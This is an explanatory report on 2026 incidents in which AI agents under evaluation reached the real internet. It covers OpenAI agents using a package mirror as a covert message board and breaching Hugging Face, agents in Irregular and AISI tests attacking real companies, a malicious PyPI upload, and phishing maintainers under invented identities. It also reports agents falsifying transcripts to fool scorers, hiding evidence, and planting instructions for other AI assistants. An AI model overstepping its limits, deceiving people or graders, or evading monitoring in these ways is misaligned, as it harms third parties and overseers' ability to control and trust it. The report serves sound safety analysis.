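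The agents also organised themselves. They took names, set up personal mailboxes, shared files, assigned work to one another and asked others to wait while they tried something. This coordination did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to reply. Anybody could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted it had impersonated another by accident and triggered something. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen published keys that day, and between them they sent 429 signed messages.

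The board also outlasted the agents that wrote on it. When a container reset, its agent lost its recent memory but its posts remained, and one agent puzzled over messages it could not remember sending. Some agents left programs running that would report to the board when the grading software started, after the agents themselves had stopped. At least one of these reports revealed part of the command that ran the grader. A laboratory would miss such reports if it assumed that communication stops when a run ends.

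The part of the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Around 1.2 million of these belonged to the agents' messages, mostly as fragments of shared files. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the remainder looked like ordinary package fetching. Most of the rest seemed to come from agents trying to reach web addresses related to their tests or to move data through the mirror. Even without understanding the messages, an operator could have seen that the cache was no longer being used mainly for packages.

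The mirror had other flaws, and on 13 July agents used a different method to take administrator control of it again. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for one version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents rapid repair as the answer to discoveries of this kind. Speed helps, but agents got past OpenAI's repair in two days.

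### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents had the answers to their tests before they attacked Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, they had a general way to work out the flag for any ExploitGym task within four hours. But the published paper about the test led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, the agents spent days on ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

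On 8 July agents began trying to fetch material about their tests from Hugging Face through the mirror, and they asked for it on the board the same day. They began looking for a way into restricted data on 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 found a dataset there that recorded another model's attempts at a similar test. It could not open the dataset, so it asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. On 10 July another agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and posted them. OpenAI counts 14, all from a public dataset on Hugging Face. Agents used them to request access to private datasets, with little success.

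Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own files, including credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

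Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not yet connect it with OpenAI. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a language model's labels of the transcripts. It also includes agents that did supporting work, such as searching the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and may include some that took part only briefly. Still, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began joined it.

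OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the motive differently. OpenAI's report treats the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
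| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had both of the top two reasons. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose wanting to understand the scorer for about 60% and wanting solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since a record of someone else's attempt might reveal both how the scorer works and a solution. But their explanation fits the circumstances better than OpenAI's, because many of these agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the board could already produce the flags.

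The agents often had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later coordinated much of the attack, reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem". PHASEONE10841's successor, which had the same task and a larger budget, hoped that Hugging Face might be hosting the practice targets. It assigned agents to look for a connection, and they found none.

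Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them. The attack was already winding down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Drop points on public sites

A folder name holds only a short text, and a server at Hugging Face could not directly read a board inside OpenAI's network. The agents used public sites as drop points, where one party leaves material and another collects it later, for larger files and for exchanges with machines outside that network.

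One of these was an ordinary user's account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The user's login details had leaked, and on 9 July agents found them in a public archive of pasted text and posted the location on the board. Until 13 July the agents used the account to store credentials, responses from other services and files for their attacks. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the platform beyond the use of this one account.

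The account also let the agents send files back in. On 13 July they placed a file there and had Artifactory fetch it, which gave them control of the mirror for the second time. They had earlier used the same account to make Artifactory store an altered copy of a practice target under the genuine target's name. Another run could then have received the altered copy instead of the genuine one, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Both cases depended on the mirror accepting material from an address that an agent had chosen, so a tester who watches only for data leaving through a mirror would miss this inbound route.

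Public datasets on Hugging Face were the other main drop point. Once agents controlled some of the company's servers, they communicated with them indirectly by leaving instructions in a public dataset. The servers collected the instructions and put the results in the same dataset, so an agent could benefit from the intrusion without accessing a compromised machine. OpenAI describes one run that only read four result files already there. Another run took a private benchmark archive and reposted it, encrypted, in a public dataset. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one.

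This kind of traffic must be hard to distinguish from normal use. Agents download datasets from Hugging Face for ordinary work, and it is even more normal for the site's own servers to read them. An allowlist that includes the site would let all of this traffic through.

The drop points helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and had come across the same account in its investigation. OpenAI then had the public files removed. It also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

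### What METR and Redwood could and could not see

Most of the figures above come from the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth around $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

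The investigators' evidence improved a great deal between visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and succeeded with three. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and could trace a quarter. It then supplied more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had dealt with the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the others to a particular agent.

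They discovered that some transcripts were partly false only when they had the larger set, and would have published without knowing this if they had stopped after the second visit. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record show a false command or result. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at fooling the scorer, with little sign of interest in fooling people. They can't rule out subtler cases.

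Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), too much for three people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Its summaries also tended to favor the agent they described. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

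The figures for agents and messages on the board are the most reliable because they come mainly from text searches and from counting entries in a copy of the cache. The findings about the number of attackers and their motives depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment.

The copy of the cache covers only the main board. Agents also left messages in at least three other parts of Artifactory, including the earlier board from 8 July. OpenAI estimates the main board held at least 95% of the unapproved communication that went through the mirror during these days. Wijk and colleagues find this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. The copy also leaves out what agents exchanged through Hugging Face datasets and other outside services. Searches of the transcripts suggest these exchanges were a small minority of the traffic.

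The copy may not be accurate, because OpenAI made it a day after agents had regained administrator control of the mirror and could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages earlier and fail, and they think significant alteration is unlikely.

They did not examine the May and June message boards, except for that one transcript, or anything after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. The public record for those periods comes from what OpenAI has said about itself.

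## What happened when tests were connected to the internet by mistake?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in the package mirror to reach the internet. Agents in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking abilities before release, ran in environments that were already connected. In 2026, agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used that connection to break into real organisations' systems. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, the agents had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

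### An open connection and a made-up name

One of Irregular's more elaborate exercises measures whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but they missed that the name they chose for this exercise matched an obscure domain.

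The coincidence would have been harmless in a closed network. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment had live access. Neither company knew this until late July. Irregular, like AISI, allows controlled internet access in some exercises for realism, so a customer can't assume that an exercise is offline. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

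Anthropic's prompts also placed no limits on where an agent could look for the flag. Irregular points out that its instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and did not direct agents to a real domain. Both can be true, because an agent that knows where its target is may still look elsewhere when it gets stuck if no rule forbids it. Irregular says this kind of incident occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, so even such a rare event was likely to happen eventually.

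Anthropic has found four incidents, involving seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. It disclosed three on 30 July. After a wider search of its transcripts, it added the fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | Route to the internet | Who was at the other end | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Directly from its container | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | The company's server stopped responding, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
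| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials that it found during the exercise | 15 systems that installed its package, and one security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Through the practice targets, which had internet access | An organisation with a neighbouring network address | The model decided that its target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same path as the research model | An unrelated third party | The model used up its token budget |

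Irregular says that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. That could explain the name that matched a real company's, but Anthropic's four incidents came from four different exercises, and only one of them involved such a name. The open connection was therefore the more important error. The agents also reached the internet by different routes, so testing for internet access only from the agent's own container would have missed some of them. A laboratory would have to test from every machine that the agent might take over.

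### The company that shared the name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it attacked the correct target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business whose application was online. It downloaded all its users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted an account. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

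The agent also found accounts in the real system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. An OpenAI model had also reached a real system. On 29 July Irregular notified OpenAI that the model had exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, and had found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had not identified any effect beyond the site's own data.

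Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. It said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta did not name the model. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said that the model had changed the company's internal systems. Meta does not appear to have published a fuller account since.

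Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular also says that several customers' models targeted the domain, so the incidents the three developers disclosed probably harmed some of the same parties. One model instead went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

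Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August to question the company's containment, anomaly detection and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. These are fair questions, but Meta could not have answered them by inspecting only its own sandboxes, because the environment belonged to Irregular, a supplier whose mistake affected three competing developers.

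### Agents that lost their targets

In the other two break-ins, the agent's practice target disappeared partway through the exercise. The research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, was working on its task as intended when the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The agent searched for it by scanning roughly 9,000 targets online, found live machines at neighbouring addresses and decided that they were practice systems for other contestants. It then broke into one with passwords and access tokens, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely.

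This agent eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic presented this in July as a hopeful sign, because the most recent of its three models was the only one to stop unprompted. But the agent had already taken more than 450 actions since it started breaking into neighbouring systems.

The model's decision to stop may also have been lucky. Anthropic later reran it from the moment it recognised the company and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these reruns. A model with a small chance of stopping at each point might eventually stop, but it could carry on indefinitely if its decisions are closely correlated. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

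The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, months before the others, although Anthropic discovered it last. The agent accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It identified the problem and used a command to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The agent tried to quit seven more times. It also explored its surroundings, found a way out to the internet and got into a third party's machine. There it found a password in a file that gave it administrator access, which it used to collect more credentials, loosen the system's settings and read one person's private information.

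A working way to quit might have prevented both incidents. When Anthropic reran the research model with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Anthropic did not run this test on Opus 4.6, but that model had already asked to stop eight times.

### How a package on PyPI reached strangers

Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a public registry. It found instructions in the fictional company's documents telling new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. If Mythos 5 published a package under that name, the company's simulated systems might install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible that they did.

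The plan required the agent and its target to have access to the same registry. Earlier in the run, the agent had noticed that the machine it controlled and the simulated employee's machine seemed to share an internet, real or simulated, so a public site could link them. PyPI could serve as that link because anyone can download what another person uploads there. For the same reason, the agent could not limit its package to its target.

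PyPI's first defence was its registration process. The agent had settled on its plan by about action 70 but published nothing until around action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to get an account, which required an email address. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with one of them, and tried to get money to pay for the number. Eventually it found a free provider that PyPI did not block. The delay would discourage most people, but an agent with many hours and no other work could keep trying.

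Once the package was public, 15 real systems installed it and ran its code. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check whether they are malicious. As far as Anthropic has reported, the fictional company never installed it. One vendor's scanner leaked its own credentials, and the agent used them to get into that vendor's live database. The vendor's sandbox had a weakness much like the one in the exercise, because code inside it could reach valuable credentials and send data out.

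Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with removing the package automatically, and later said this took less than an hour. Hakan's *The recent Anthropic security incident* (2026) concludes from PyPI's public records that the package appeared on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits the removal to a security expert in Vienna who discovered the package and warned about it. Both accounts could be right if the expert's warning led to the quarantine.

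Hakan also found 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages. This is consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 systems, because the agent published three versions and one system can download a package more than once. The popular package with a similar name had about 778,000 downloads the same day. Hakan calculates that if 1% of those users had installed the malicious package by mistake, it could have stolen thousands of credentials within a day. The 1% is an illustration and probably much too high, since almost nobody had reason to type the malicious package's name, but it shows why it mattered that the package was removed quickly.

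The quarantine stopped the package, but Mythos 5 was already preparing another one when the session timed out. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, five days after the upload, when it first found, during its review, transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet.

### What the models believed about their surroundings

In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it was based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Its researchers had since questioned the models at different points in the transcripts and rerun them with the evidence edited. They concluded that the models had often interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

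Mythos 5 came close to recognising early on that it was connected to the real internet. At action 81, it remarked that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then convinced itself that this was not the real PyPI. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' genuine security certificates, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged. When security scanners installed its package, it decided that they were scripted actors in the exercise.

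To test whether the model could have recognised that it was on the real internet, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the history that led up to it. These copies judged that 79% of the results likely came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated a result as evidence of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It seems to have been able to recognise the internet, but not to have used that ability once it was committed to a plan.

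Evidence that its surroundings were real changed what the model said more than what it did. In reruns from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding such evidence raised the share in which it said its surroundings were real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added evidence. One unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it searched for a simulated registry to use instead.

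It is harder to tell whether the model secretly knew its surroundings were real. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated, the text contained some indication that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false content. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

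The research model did investigate, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests with mixed results. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. This was a poor inference, because someone is far more likely to leave a connection open by mistake than to copy the internet. The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns. When the researchers asked it about its reasoning afterwards, it always admitted to at least some bias.

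When questioned during the attack, Opus 4.7 said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had authorisation 75% of the time, usually reasoning that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was only reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Similarly, the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated but assumed that the machines it attacked were part of the exercise.

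The prompt's false statement that the agent had no internet access made all of these mistakes easier to make. If a website responds anyway, either the prompt is wrong or the website is fake. Testers often make their simulations realistic, as Anthropic noted in July, so a convincing website is only weak evidence that the site is real. The statement could also have misled Opus 4.7, which took being able to reach the company from the exercise network as a sign that the company was taking part. That inference is much more reasonable if the network is supposed to be closed.

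But the prompt can't explain everything, since fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence when they saw it out of context. Anthropic also suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. It does not seem to have rerun the exercises without the false sentence, which would be the most direct test of the prompt's effect.

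Before these incidents, evaluators had worried about models that recognise a test and behave better because of it. In its March review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended that the company look more deeply into this ability, known as evaluation awareness. In Irregular's exercises, however, the models mistook real events for part of a test, and they behaved worse because an attack is what the tester wants in a hacking exercise.

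Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and AI graders classified much of it. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a separate, lighter exercise based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Irregular's promised white paper on running such tests safely does not seem to have appeared either. Anthropic has, however, released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which is 1,022 pages long by Hakan's count.

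## How have agents used email and public posts to reach people?

The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package were automated scanners, so no one had to trust the package for it to run. In other tests, agents wrote to people, who could decide what to do about the message. A tester had asked for one of these messages. Agents sent others through email accounts the operators had provided, and the most serious came from an agent that invented several people to win over a stranger.

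### An email that a tester asked for

The best-known message came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to a limited group. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, an early version was working in a secured sandbox meant to reach only a small number of services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. The model found an exploit that gave it broad internet access, then emailed the researcher, who was in a park at the time.

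The user had asked for both the escape and the email, so they show that the model was capable of these actions, but not that it would take them on its own initiative. The model then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked, apparently to demonstrate its success.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, makes the same distinction by covering only the posts and leaving out the escape and the email. One news report in the database says instead that the model accessed the internet "without authorisation", which is misleading because escaping was its assignment.

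The posts were potentially more harmful than the email because they publicly described a method for defeating one of Anthropic's sandboxes, while the email went to a researcher who knew about the test. The sites were hard to find, though, and the available evidence does not show that anyone misused the information.

Anthropic also cautions that the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model did not show that it could reach any internal systems or get the weights, which it would need to operate independently of Anthropic. Outside testers found that an early snapshot could break out of sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. The failure to find new exploits is less reassuring than it was in April,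 because by July OpenAI's agents were exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package mirror.

Another early version was preparing code-related material for an Anthropic employee and, against that person's intent, posted it as a public gist, a GitHub page for sharing snippets that anyone on the internet can read. The model was probably not trying to reach anyone, since a gist is a convenient way to hand over a file. The AI Incident Database also lists a September 2026 case in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts 53 times.

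Early versions of Mythos Preview also obtained credentials for messaging services that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them. An agent that isn't given an email password may therefore still be able to send email.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It attributes them to reckless attempts to finish a task rather than a hidden goal, and considers the final version much improved but not free of the problem. Its automated audits had not revealed how serious the risk was, partly because they poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers, which give an agent the time and means to contact someone.

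### One agent, several names

During AISI's tests in July 2026, agents sent messages that nobody had asked for. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. The other two actions came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run.

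The high rate of one in five comes from one difficult challenge, run with the cyber classifiers off and the internet open, so it can't be applied to ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so they weren't independent.

Willison (2026) reproduces much of the account in AISI's technical report of that effort, which lasted about 34 hours. The agent searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a public software project that it mistook for part of the exercise. It decided on a supply-chain attack, which delivers malicious code through software that other people trust. To do this, it submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. Only a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, could accept it.

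The agent therefore had to persuade someone. It researched the maintainers' public profiles and opened several GitHub accounts, using anonymity tools to get past the site's checks for bots, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. It then used one of the accounts to endorse the change, posing as a user who had reviewed it. The agent emailed both maintainers under made-up names and sent five file transfers through an online service. Some of its messages carried harmful code, while others only tried to persuade. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages for a maintainer.

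AISI had deliberately left internet access open, so no network rule kept the agent from contacting these people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompt can't fully explain the behavior.

The attempt failed when a maintainer refused the change and a GitHub user warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this, rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence, and described the malicious part as an accident. It had a second invented user confirm this explanation, and planned to delay that reply by a few minutes so it would look independent. It also considered returning under a new identity.

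A member of the public who was suspicious of some of the agent's code ran it in an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent briefly controlled this container and looked for GitHub credentials but recovered nothing. AISI found no evidence that it got any further. The runs ended when AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic. GitHub then confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

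AISI says its investigation has not identified any resulting real-world harm. This is true only if harm excludes the time strangers spent dealing with a false contributor and the agent's brief control of a stranger's container. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that hacking agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and no filters. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The set-up did invite trouble, since deceiving people is an ordinary part of hacking and AISI hadn't forbidden it. But a human tester with the same brief would not normally treat a stranger's project as a legitimate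 target, even without a rule against it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes. He takes this as a sign that the problem is hard to fix and not peculiar to one company's training.

AISI regarded deception aimed at people as the new element. According to The Record, it noted that the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed involved no such deception, and that in the cases METR had documented earlier, models had tried to deceive automated graders. However, one OpenAI agent attached a misleading description to its malicious code, and a person at Hugging Face might have read that description. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's agents pursued individuals by name, as Mythos 5 did.

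### Notes for other agents

Some of the public posts in AISI's tests were for other agents. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with any others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. According to The Record, agents in separate sessions shared credentials in this way, and one wrote rules for the rest in a shared repository. That agent explained how to avoid using up their shared request limit and asked everyone to post any solutions they found.

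AISI had put these agents in separate virtual machines, but every machine could reach GitHub. OpenAI's agents had used a package mirror as a message board in much the same way, but OpenAI owned the mirror and could take it offline. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had created. Chaos Labs reports that one run created 145 repositories and 33 software releases.

Public posts can also reach unintended readers. Anyone browsing GitHub could have picked up the credentials that the agents left there for one another, and an agent built on another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did pick up a token.

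Willison describes one note in which the agent imitated an automated message and falsely claimed that the malicious change had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it. The agent left the note for the next AI agent to read. A coding assistant with permission to merge changes might have acted on it without any person seeing it.

### Did the agent know that it was writing to people?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the obvious remedy would be to tell agents clearly when they are dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested whether this would have been enough.

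The researchers went back to the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious change. In long runs, the test software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary because the full transcript no longer fits. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then asked the model direct questions or let it continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the replies, so nothing reached the outside world.

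With an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An operator would normally put such a rule in the prompt, not in a summary, so a real instruction might work better than this one did. The rule's placement is less likely to explain the larger result, that Mythos 5 went ahead even though it could say that its target was a person and that the attack would hurt them.

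Mythos 5's reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real were often poor. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached that conclusion more often the further it got into the task. They call this motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic concluded about the same model's upload to PyPI.

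In these replays, six of the seven models that the researchers compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, possibly in part because it suspected that its behaviour was being tested. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. In separate simulated challenges, AISI saw other models attack outsiders too, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers.

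Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. At one point in the original transcript, that model appeared to stop summarising and state that it would not assist with social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access, before resuming the summary. According to The Record, AISI took this as support for the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The apparent refusal is weak evidence about what Mythos 5 believed, but it does suggest that the agent's plan was explicit enough for a smaller model to recognise it from the text.

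Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, citing overreach and dishonesty. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### Agents with their own email accounts

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, which has run a group of agents for hours a day since April 2025 and sets them open-ended goals. The organisers give each agent a computer and a Google account, so the agents don't have to find their own way to send email. Adam Binksmith, one of the experiment's creators, has explained that the organisers want to see how well agents handle real-world tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, which require contacting people.

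Email was therefore an approved channel here, unlike the invented identities in AISI's tests, but the organisers had not settled whom the agents could write to. In October 2025 they set the goal of reducing global poverty, and the agents emailed more than 50 charities without getting a reply, according to AI Digest, the site that publishes the experiment. The agents later sent over 120 emails to promote a puzzle game. Both figures come from summaries that a language model wrote, so they may not be exact.

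Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, quotes a blog post from that November in which the organisers reported that four Claude models had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so well under 300 people can have received anything, which may be why the charities never answered.

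By Christmas the agents had become better at finding real addresses. The organisers had told them to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers. It found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a change to Go's code. It sent him a thank-you note on Christmas Day, shortly after sending similar notes to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other programming languages. Another agent, built on GPT-5.2, thanked an educational charity.

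Pike responded furiously in public. The email disclosed that an AI system had sent it, named the project, and contained no deception or requests. It was harmless compared with Mythos 5's emails, but it was still unwelcome, and even a message that breaks no rules can use up a stranger's time and goodwill. Willison objected less to the errors in these emails than to their being sent without human review.

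Within about a day, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, both in their prompt and in separate messages. Binksmith reported that the agents were complying so far, and conceded that the organisers should probably have made the change when the agents started writing to charities.

Removing an agent's email account closes the channel only if the network also blocks the alternatives. Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy because the organisers could have taken the accounts away, then realised that an agent with a browser and open internet access could register for free email elsewhere. Mythos 5 did this the following July to get its PyPI account.

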